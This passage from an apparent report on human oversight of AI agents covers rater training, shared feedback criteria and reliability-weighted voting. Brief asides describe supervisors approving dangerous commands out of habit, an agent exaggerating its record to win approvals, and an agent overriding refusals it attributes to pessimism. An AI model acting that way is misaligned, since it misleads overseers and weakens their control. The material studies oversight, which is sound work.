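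A different kind of course teaches people to watch closely and take notes. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* reports that the 1994 meta-analysis found such courses improved appraisal accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations and observation accuracy by 0.49. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.77 puts the average trained rater ahead of about 78% of untrained ones. But few studies have tested these courses, and at least one had inconclusive results.

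Training may also help more than adding people. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues used ratings of presentations from a simulated selection procedure to compare assessor teams that differed in size, training and professional background. Of the three factors, training had the strongest effect on accuracy.

Training can reduce inconsistency between raters but not eliminate it, according to *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for medical education. The guidelines report that doctors who watch the same consultation rate a trainee differently whichever form they use, and that they prioritize different aspects of performance and apply different standards. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, which studied handlers of search dogs, found that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for some raters and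 suggests that they may also need examples and discussion.

Like annotators, these raters judge finished work, so the results may not fully apply to people who approve a robot's requests in advance. Training a robot's supervisors should be easier in one respect, though, because anyone can count how many doors a robot has damaged, while the experts' scores in a rating experiment are opinions. A course could show recordings of the robot approaching doors, ask supervisors to predict the outcome, and then reveal it. By the end, Ada and Ben should both expect damage at about 5% of wooden doors and 75% of glass ones.

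### What changes with experience

Many people who supervise AI agents learn about them simply by using them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

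Experienced users seem to move from having the agent ask first to letting it act while they watch. They may have learned what it does well and when to step in. But this is a correlation with experience, not a trial of training. Anthropic notes that the default setting pushes newcomers toward manual approval, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

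When users interrupted Claude Code, they did so in 32% of cases to supply missing technical context or corrections, in 17% because it was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 5% because they had changed the requirements. A system that learns from overrides would mistake impatience for distrust if it treated every interruption as a sign that the supervisor considered the action unsafe.

Knowing the tool is also different from knowing the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated users' expertise at the task in about 400,000 sessions. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if the task was to reconcile accounts. Novices achieved verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. This suggests that working knowledge of the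 task brings most of the benefit. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made the user look more expert.

### Approvals out of habit

Some approvals are almost no evidence of what a supervisor believes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high rate alone is not alarming. To find out how carefully people look, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

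A learner can infer little from such approvals. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous, and that users approve 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.89%. A refusal raises it to 4.5%, so refusals are much more informative, but they are also much rarer.

A feedback profile fitted to users who approve by habit would predict their answers very well. But a competence-aware system would treat their near-certain approval as evidence of its own high competence. It would then ask for permission to act without supervision, and these users might well approve that too.

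Better information about the system might not solve this. The testers' performance fell within a single session, which suggests they lost attention rather than knowledge. Asking fewer and more important questions may help more. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do consider some requests carefully, although a plan also gives them more to object to. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic, whose automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, published the results to support making automated review the default.

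### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make training for some supervisors a legal duty. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. *Article 14* requires the system itself to let its overseers understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and override or stop the system.

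Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2, 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. Most systems in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

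The same regulation weakened a broader duty. Providers and users of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. According to the regulation, the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

The oversight articles set no test of competence, so an organization could meet its training duty even if its supervisors still misjudge the system. The articles may also put too much weight on awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause this bias. The Claude Code experiment supports this concern, because the testers became less careful as the prompts accumulated.

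### Correcting for the supervisor's beliefs

An agent could also take a supervisor's beliefs into account when it interprets feedback, instead of trying to change them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a theory of how to do this. It discusses an early experiment in which an AI system had to learn to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and people judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to hold it, so people gave positive feedback for the wrong behavior. A system with a model of their beliefs could have learned from this feedback that grasping the ball was good.

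Lang and Forré describe an outcome by its features, such as whether a door opens and whether it suffers damage. Each person assigns a value to each feature, but the person's feedback depends on which features the person thinks are present:

- true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value to the person)
- feedback = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value to the person)

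If the agent knows the believed strengths, it can infer the person's values from the feedback. It can then apply those values to what actually happens.

Ben's refusals show the difference this makes. Suppose Ben can score requests as well as answer them, and gives a request at a wooden door a score of −1. This is a gain of 9 from letting the robot open the door, minus an expected loss of 0.5 × 20 = 10 from damage. The agent knows the gain and has to infer v, the loss Ben assigns to damage. If it assumes that Ben knows the true risk of 5%, it solves 9 − 0.05v = −1 and gets v = 200. That is Cleo's value, so the agent has mistaken Ben's pessimism about the risk for a strong aversion to damage. If it knows that Ben expects damage half the time, it solves 9 − 0.5v = −1 and gets the correct value, 20. At the true risk, the request is worth 9 − 0.05 × 20 = 8 to Ben, so he would approve it if he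 knew that risk.

If the agent doesn't know how much Ben values the gain either, it has two unknowns and needs another score. A second score at a door where Ben also expects a 50% risk would add nothing, but a score of 7 at a door where he expects a 10% risk would determine both values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that ambiguity remains when a change in the person's values would change the true evaluation of some outcome but none of the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the agent can reproduce the features of every possible outcome by scaling and adding the combinations of features that the person expects.

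The method depends on knowing what Ben believes, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify such beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every pairing of values and feedback that the exact one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest adapting large AI models to build the broader model, but did not test the idea experimentally.

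Acting on corrected feedback would be risky. Ben may have refused because of a loose hinge, and an agent that attributed his refusal to pessimism would open the door even though he was right to refuse. It would be safer for the agent to respect the refusal, tell Ben that the robot damages only 5% of wooden doors, and ask again at the next one. This would train the supervisor who needs it and give him a chance to mention the hinge. Someone would have to check what the agent tells people about its record, since an agent trained to win approvals could learn to exaggerate its successes.

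### Preferences and updates

After successful training, Ada and Ben would agree at every door in the example. Training would not stop Cleo from refusing at wooden doors, because Cleo already knows the risk and assigns damage a cost of 200. A trainer who attributed these refusals to ignorance would pressure Cleo to accept a risk that Cleo understands and doesn't want to take.

Training also goes out of date when developers change the system. Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, according to the company, so anyone who learned the system's limits in August may have been too cautious by December.

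Some updates require retraining only some supervisors. If a new version of the robot damaged only 1% of wooden doors, Ada and Ben would be right to approve whether or not they had heard about the change, because they should accept any risk below 45%. Cleo's limit is 4.5%, so Cleo should also approve, but would keep refusing until told about the change. Once Cleo's answers changed, the robot's records of the old refusals would be out of date, and it would have to give them less weight.

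## Giving supervisors common criteria

Training would bring Ada and Ben into agreement because both were wrong about the robot. Two supervisors who understand it equally well may still set different limits, for example on how heavy a door it should open. Feedback criteria are written rules for what to approve, refuse or prefer, and they replace each supervisor's own standard with a shared one.

### One rule for two supervisors

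Suppose one supervisor approves doors of up to 20 kilograms and another approves doors of up to 40, so they disagree about every door in between. The building's manager tells both to approve only light doors with no one behind them. This rule alone changes little, because each supervisor can keep their own idea of "light". The manager also has to define "light", for instance as 30 kilograms or less.

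The table uses the earlier penalties (10 for a person opening a door, 2 for asking, 1 for the robot opening it) and covers only the disputed doors. It assumes that the robot records weight, that the supervisors work equal shifts, and that half the disputed doors weigh less than 30 kilograms.

| Arrangement | Average cost per disputed door |
|---|---|
| No rule, pooled profile: the robot always asks | 7.5 |
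| No rule, personal profiles: it asks only the lenient supervisor | 6.5 |
| Common limit of 20 kg: it leaves these doors to a person | 10 |
| Common limit of 30 kg: it asks at half of them | 6.5 |
| Common limit of 40 kg: it asks at all of them | 3 |

Any of the three limits would end the disagreement about weight, but the cost ranges from 3 to 10 depending on the limit. With the 20-kilogram limit, the robot does worse than it did when its supervisors disagreed. That limit could still be right, because these costs don't include damage and injuries.

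Supervisors who follow the rule can also disagree about whether there is "no one behind them" because they have different information. One standing at the door may hear footsteps that a colleague watching through a camera can't. The manager could add that anyone who can't tell should refuse, but the colleague at the camera would then refuse more often, and the two might still disagree about how sure they need to be. Installing a window in the door would help more than adding to the rule.

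### Writing, testing and revising a rule

Few rules work as first written, so their writers test and revise them. One test uses gold-standard cases, for which the writers have already agreed on the answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI used such a test to choose annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. The company treated 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff.

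With a single pass mark, a supervisor can pass despite a serious gap. If only 2 of 20 test doors have someone behind them, a supervisor who never checks for people can score 90%. A better test would include many such doors and score them separately. Kraus and Kroll also recommend practice rounds and a small pilot study, which can show whether supervisors disagree because the instructions are unclear or because the task depends on personal judgment.

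Disputed cases then show where the rule needs work. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe doing this at Cisco, where they classify conversations with AI systems as harassment, hate speech or nonviolent crime. They started with three sets of rules for each category: a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and the instructions in their software. These contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Berlin and Swanda debated each contradiction, recorded a ruling, and merged everything into one document per category, with the harassment document running to over 300 lines.

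They then have AI models from different companies apply the document to real conversations. When two models disagree, an AI tool looks for the passage that caused the dispute and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. They rerun the models on the same conversations to check that the amendment settled the dispute without creating new ones. The building's manager could work the same way. If two supervisors disagreed about a light door with someone walking away behind it, the manager might rule that only people within two meters count.

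### Prescriptive and descriptive labeling

A common rule makes sense only if everyone is supposed to give the same answer. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labeling. In prescriptive labeling, every annotator applies one belief, which the guidelines spell out. In descriptive labeling, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. A prescriptive question to a door supervisor would be "Does this request meet the rule?" A descriptive one would be "Would you let the robot open this door?"

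When annotators disagree in prescriptive labeling, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and both problems can be fixed. In descriptive labeling, the disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a slip, and the instructions give no way to tell which. Descriptive labeling is also expensive because it needs enough of the right annotators. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected judgments from 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples. They argue that most datasets were built without deliberately following either approach, so their labels neither record a range of opinions nor follow one standard consistently.

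They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, which 60 annotators in three groups of 20 labeled as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. People who received it seem to have used their own judgment, like those asked for a personal view. This is good evidence that detail matters, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and showed everyone the same posts. But the evidence comes from a single task and measures only agreement, not the quality of the guidelines.

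### How consistently people apply written rules

More recent tests show that written rules do not guarantee agreement. *CompOrca* (2026), *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) and *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) all compared two sets of human answers to the same cases:

| Source | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CompOrca* | Does the response comply with the request? | 96.7% | 0.93 |
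| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does the response violate this requirement? | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Yes-or-no questions about transcripts of AI agents | 68% | 0.27 |
| *Historical Backtesting* | Does the research substantially resolve the question? | not given | 0.17 |

The wording of the rules seems to explain part of the range, but not all of it, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. The guidelines for *CompOrca* included a rule for a common borderline case. A response that calls a question unanswerable counts as compliance only if the request offered that as an answer option. By contrast, the guidelines in *Historical Backtesting* didn't specify how skeptical a reader should be before calling a question "substantially resolved". Its two annotators were a non-expert and a professional team, which may also have widened the gap.

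Longer rules can be hard for people to apply consistently. Berlin and Swanda gave human annotators the full documents and measured how often three of them were not unanimous about the user's intent. This happened in 2.3% of conversations for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment and 30.1% for nonviolent crime, a much broader category. Three AI models given the same documents were not unanimous in 1.4%, 3.8% and 8.4% of conversations, respectively. The human annotators sometimes put a conversation in a neighboring category instead of checking the rule they were meant to apply. They also reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking the rule's conditions.

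Berlin and Swanda think that such documents exceed what people can hold in mind, so annotators fall back on intuition. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, but it is plausible, and it would matter even more for someone who has seconds to decide whether to stop a robot. In many of the AI models' remaining disagreements, each model relied on a different passage of the same document, and a person could settle the matter only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The door supervisors similarly have to decide how sure they must be that no one is there.

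*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which physicians judged whether AI responses to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance, which the data can't separate because no physician judged the same case twice.

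Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when medicine had no clear answer, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Supplying missing facts may therefore reduce disagreement more than refining the criteria, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Published behavior specifications are harder still to apply consistently, because they cover so many situations. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three AI models check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The three flagged 48.1%, 36.5% and 35.5% of the responses as problematic, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.42. Most disputes arose because the models interpreted the principles differently. They disagreed, for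 example, about whether a response that leaves out relevant information is fully factual.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's views with the Model Spec. About 1,000 participants ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference, and a model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The rankings matched about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements were in areas such as political and sexual content. Because the participants weren't applying the Model Spec, this figure measures how well its rules match people's opinions, not how consistently people could follow them.

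### Three roles for annotators

Coyne argues that developers often ask people for feedback without deciding why their answers should count. Annotators can have three roles. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule any answer they consider wrong. In the second, evidence, annotators help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Ignoring this evidence would be irrational. In the third, authority, annotators are entitled to decide, and their answers bind the designers because of who gave them.

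Each role calls for different choices:

| Role | Whom to select | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people likely to answer as the designers would | gold-standard cases, agreement | one answer per case |
| Evidence about a fact | people with relevant knowledge | agreement | usually one answer per case |
| Evidence about a community's views | a representative sample, or good judges of its views | neither gold-standard cases nor agreement | keep the share who gave each answer |
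| Authority | a random or representative group | neither gold-standard cases nor agreement | whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The wording of the question should also fit the role. Asking what best fits company policy suggests extension, while asking whether a system should be able to produce an output suggests authority. InstructGPT's designers openly chose extension, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In a 2022 project that Coyne classifies as evidence, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter annotators by agreement. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups decide and in what proportion.

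Coyne thinks a single annotator has no authority over a public system. A representative group can gain that authority, much as a randomly chosen legislature might, if the developer also agrees to be bound.

Some combinations of roles contradict each other. Annotators can't hold independent authority if designers remove everyone who disagrees with them. Extension and evidence usually compete as well, unless the designers simply want to follow the facts or the community's view. But evidence and authority can coexist. For example, people may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because a fair procedure selected the jurors.

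Annotators may disagree because they are unsure of their role. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that this left them to guess whether to follow company policy, their own understanding or community standards. Two careful people who guessed differently would give conflicting answers, and a developer who discarded one person's answers as unreliable would be rejecting a reasonable reading of the instructions.

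Coyne therefore recommends different procedures for different kinds of questions. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, so annotators should supply evidence. Tone has no correct answer, and the company may reasonably decide it. For politically controversial topics, Coyne favors letting a representative group decide. This leaves open how much weight each answer should get when they conflict, such as when a truthful response is also offensive. Coyne accepts that designers would have to ask again who is entitled to resolve these conflicts.

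### When a common rule is legitimate

The three roles can help us decide when supervisors should have to follow the same rule. Suppose the manager is entitled to decide which doors the robot may open and employs supervisors to carry out that decision. The supervisors are applying the manager's judgment, so any departure from the manager's rule is an error that common criteria remove.

Whether someone is behind a door is a matter of evidence. A rule can help here by ensuring that supervisors all answer the same question, such as whether anyone is within two meters, but it shouldn't determine their answer. If a rule required supervisors to assume that corridors are empty after six in the evening, ten reports of an empty corridor would contain no more information than the rule.

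The hard case is Cleo, who understands the robot but cares far more than others about damage to doors. If Cleo supervises on the manager's behalf, a common rule may properly override this preference. If the door leads to Cleo's own office, Cleo may be entitled to refuse, and the rule would remove from the feedback the preference the robot was supposed to learn. Coyne's doubts about lone annotators don't apply, since Cleo is deciding about one door, not a system for the public.

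Standardizing criteria can lose some supervisors' preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, asked about 1,000 people to rate and write criteria for AI responses to contested questions. The full dataset has an average of 15.4 criteria per question, including some that conflict. The core version keeps at most four per question that are highly rated and compatible. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid unrequested religious commentary and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The core criteria for that question don't mention Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

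The two versions nevertheless performed almost equally well in a test, each putting about three-quarters of response pairs in the same order as the participants' average ranking. Comparing them with an average is a poor way to detect the loss of minority views, because the average gives those views little weight.

People can also be given authority to set the rule instead of deciding each case. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses the principles and an AI model applies them. The building's residents could likewise vote on a weight limit that supervisors then enforce. In OpenAI's survey, participants supplied evidence while the company kept the authority to decide. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. Coyne warns that a developer who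 blurs the distinction between consulting people and giving them authority can appear to share responsibility for a system's behavior while keeping control of it.

### Agreement on a mistaken rule

Even when a common rule is legitimate, it may be wrong, and high agreement may only show that everyone is following it. In the television study mentioned earlier, for example, coders agreed on an absurd classification. The door rule has a similar flaw, because it doesn't mention glass. In the earlier example, the robot damages 75% of glass doors, at a cost of 20 each time. When only Ada approved these requests, the average cost was 15. If all supervisors follow the rule and approve light glass doors, the average cost rises to 2 + 1 + 0.75 × 20 = 18, although leaving the door to a person would cost 10. The robot would see perfect agreement and might ask to open glass doors unwatched.

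*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a real case of this kind. The Model Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic safety advice and to disclaim expertise. AI judges followed the wording and marked several models as violating this rule for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have prevented the harm.

Criteria can also miss what experts notice. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. When the lawyers chose the better of two documents, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. When they scored documents against detailed criteria written by experts, the correlation was only 0.150, and each assessment took more than twice as long. The direct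 comparisons produced good overall rankings even though individual lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues in only 66.2% of them.

Part of this advantage may be due to document length. The better documents were usually longer, and further comparisons with the lengths reversed suggested that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them was associated with length. The criteria may also have been poorly suited to these differences in quality. More generally, Kraus and Kroll advise against defining vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can stop annotators from using what they know about the world.

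Still, a written rule is visible, as Röttger and colleagues point out, so people can examine and challenge it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly argues for publishing explicit rules and revising them in response to feedback. A mistake in a shared rule is also easier to correct than the same mistake in many people's habits, because a single edit, such as changing "light doors" to "light wooden doors", would correct it for every supervisor.

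But someone first has to notice the mistake, and a review that starts from disputed cases can't reveal an error that everyone shares. Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies partly because related models may have the same biases. The manager can check more directly by counting damaged doors. Supervisors could also follow the rule but record when they would have decided otherwise. If most of them did this at glass doors, the manager would learn that the rule was wrong even though every answer complied with it.

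## Weighting supervisors by how reliable they are

Training and common criteria are meant to change how supervisors answer. An agent can also give more weight to supervisors who are right more often. This makes sense only for questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the robot can open a particular door without damaging it. A supervisor's reliability is the probability that they answer such a question correctly.

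### The log-odds rule

A door is good if the robot can open it without damage, and bad otherwise. One supervisor, who is right 90% of the time, says that a door is good. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say that it is bad. If the door is good, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is bad, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. When good and bad doors are equally common, the chance that this one is good is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the supervisors say it is bad.

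The same calculation works for any number of supervisors. If a supervisor with reliability p says "good", this multiplies the odds that the door is good by p / (1 − p). If the supervisor says "bad", it divides the odds by the same factor. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the answers become a weighted vote:

log-odds of good = log prior odds + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

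Here xᵢ is +1 if supervisor i says "good" and −1 if they say "bad", and the prior odds reflect how common good doors are. In the example, the first supervisor has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each. The total is about 1.39, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Six supervisors with 60% reliability would be needed to outvote the first one. A supervisor who guesses has a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

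*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this rule is the best possible if supervisors err independently and their reliabilities are known. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with two supervisors, the rule follows the more reliable one. In the example, it also follows the most reliable of the three supervisors, so it is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority vote.

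The weaker supervisors still affect how sure the robot should be, which matters when a mistake would be serious. As before, once the robot has asked, opening the door itself rather than leaving it to a person saves 9. If damage is a loss of 60, the robot should open the door only when the chance of damage is below 15%. When the best supervisor says "good", that chance is about 5% if both colleagues agree, 10% if one does and 20% if neither does. So the robot should leave the door to a person if both colleagues object.

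Reliabilities are estimates, and those based on small tests can be misleading. A supervisor who judges ten out of ten test doors correctly has an estimated reliability of 100% and an infinite weight, enough to overrule any number of colleagues. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake lowers the estimate to 11/12 and the weight to 2.4. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand emotions, starts from a stronger assumption, in effect expecting each annotator to be right 80% to 90% of the time.

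### Learning reliability without the correct answers

If the robot can find out afterwards which doors were good, it can count each supervisor's mistakes. Often nobody knows the correct answers, but agreement provides a clue, because accurate people tend to agree with one another. Suppose the same three supervisors judge many doors, half of them good. The best supervisor agrees with each of the others at 58% of doors, while those two agree with each other at only 52%. If aᵢⱼ is the share of doors at which supervisors i and j agree, then independent errors imply that

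2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Three supervisors give three such equations, enough to find three reliabilities. For the best supervisor, (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p is either 0.9 or 0.1. Agreement alone doesn't show which is correct, because three people who are usually wrong would agree just as often as three who are usually right. The calculation also requires roughly 2,500 doors to distinguish 52% agreement from the 50% that guessing would produce.

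Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that works for any number of observers and categories. They were interested in medical records, where clinicians may disagree and nobody knows the patient's true condition. Applied to doors, the method has four steps:

1. Guess the correct answers, for example by majority vote.
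2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each supervisor makes each kind of mistake and how common good doors are.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each door is good, as in the log-odds rule.
4. Return to step 2, now counting each door as partly good and partly bad according to its probability, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The table shows this process for the three supervisors. To keep the arithmetic simple, each supervisor has a single reliability, and the share of good doors is fixed at half.

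| Round | Best supervisor | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% |
| Final | 90% | 60% |

At first, the majority vote makes the weaker supervisors look more reliable than they are, because their own answers count toward the majority. The best supervisor does not outweigh the other two together until the sixth round, and that person's estimated reliability takes more than a hundred rounds to come close to 90%. Dawid and Skene called their method "slow but sure". It is sure to improve the fit to the recorded answers, but it may stop at a solution that is only the best among similar ones. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), it is generally hard to tell how good that solution is.

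The full method gives each supervisor a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each answer for each true category. The matrix can describe how strict a supervisor is as well as how careless. Suppose a lenient supervisor approves 95% of good doors and 60% of bad ones. An approval multiplies the odds that a door is good by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while a refusal divides them by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. The robot should therefore give this supervisor's rare refusals more weight than the approvals, a difference that a single reliability score would not capture.

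Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, found differences of this kind among five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays. Four recognized healthy teeth very accurately but were worse at detecting decay, and the fifth was better at detecting it. They also reanalyzed Dawid and Skene's original data, in which five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The model assigned 40 patients to a category with near certainty, and the anaesthetists' most common mistake was to be one point off. They write that a simpler model, which treats all wrong answers as equally likely, fits slightly better, but by their figures the full model fits better. They warn that the standard procedure often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 and makes the results look too certain. Their software instead calculates a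 range of plausible values by default.

### Reliability in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and human feedback can speed this up. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise, an earlier method in which a single trainer labels each action right or wrong. Advise must be given in advance how often the trainer is right. The extended version estimates this for each of several trainers while the agent learns, and multiplies their evidence together as in the log-odds rule.

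The agent judges the trainers using what it has learned from the game. Suppose its experience and a trainer's feedback together give an action a 90% chance of being the best one. If the trainer has approved the action three times and rejected it once, the new estimate of the trainer's reliability is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.7. The agent repeats this calculation, then averages the results over the situations it encounters.

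Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a version of Pac-Man with a five-by-five grid. Eight simulated trainers, with reliabilities from 0.2 to 0.9, each had a 20% chance of giving feedback. The estimated reliabilities converged to the true values, and the agent did better than both an agent without feedback and one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time. In runs with one trainer, a trainer with a reliability of 0.2 helped about as much as one with 0.8, because the agent learned to reverse the less reliable trainer's feedback.

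The agent could discover that a trainer was usually wrong because the game itself rewarded it for winning and penalized it for losing. A robot that needs permission shouldn't copy the agent, because it would then treat some people's refusals as encouragement.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) addresses a harder case, in which all rewards come from the trainers. The system initially sets its trust in each trainer at 0.5, then updates it to (α + 1) / (α + β + 2), where α and β measure the evidence for and against the trainer. α increases when the trainer agrees with the answer the system chooses, and β increases when the trainer disagrees. Either increase is larger when the system is more confident. At first the system mostly adds up the trust on each side, because early estimates are too unreliable to multiply. As evidence accumulates, it relies more on multiplying the odds.

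In the first experiment, 50 simulated trainers each answered about 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The combined method was nearly always the most accurate. Simple voting was slightly better when all trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time, as expected when there are no differences in reliability to learn. The combined method's advantage was statistically significant in 487 of 900 comparisons.

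In the second experiment, five simulated trainers guided an agent across a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs. The system stored earlier feedback and usually requested more only when its confidence in the answer was low. When the trainers were right 70% of the time on average, the agent scored about 90% on closeness to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with one trainer. Requesting feedback after every action took around ten times as much feedback and produced no better results.

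These early studies used very small worlds and no human trainers. The simulated trainers made random mistakes of exactly the kind the methods assume. Guo and colleagues also assume that more than half the trainers do better than guessing. Without this assumption, the system could learn to trust the trainers who are wrong, because trainers earn trust by agreeing with the answer it chooses. Reliability estimates could also help an agent choose which trainer to ask, but that raises separate questions about cost.

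### A noise parameter for each annotator

For choices between two outputs, the counterpart of reliability is a noise parameter for each annotator. The standard formula converts the difference between two reward scores into a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several studies that first multiply this difference by an annotator's own parameter, β:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b)))).

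If output a leads by 2.2 points, an annotator with β = 1 chooses it 90% of the time, and one with β = 0.18 chooses it 60% of the time. If it leads by only 0.2 points, even the first annotator chooses it just 55% of the time. Mistakes are therefore more common when two outputs are close in quality. This is realistic, but the formula can't easily describe a careful annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead assumes that annotators judge some share of cases carefully and flip a coin for the rest. Someone who is careful 80% of the time would then reject an obviously better output 10% of the time.

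Newer methods build these estimates into the training of language models. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each recorded choice is correct by combining the annotator's reliability with the model's own prediction. If an annotator is right 80% of the time but the model gives the chosen response only a 20% chance of being better, the method estimates a 50% chance that the choice is correct.

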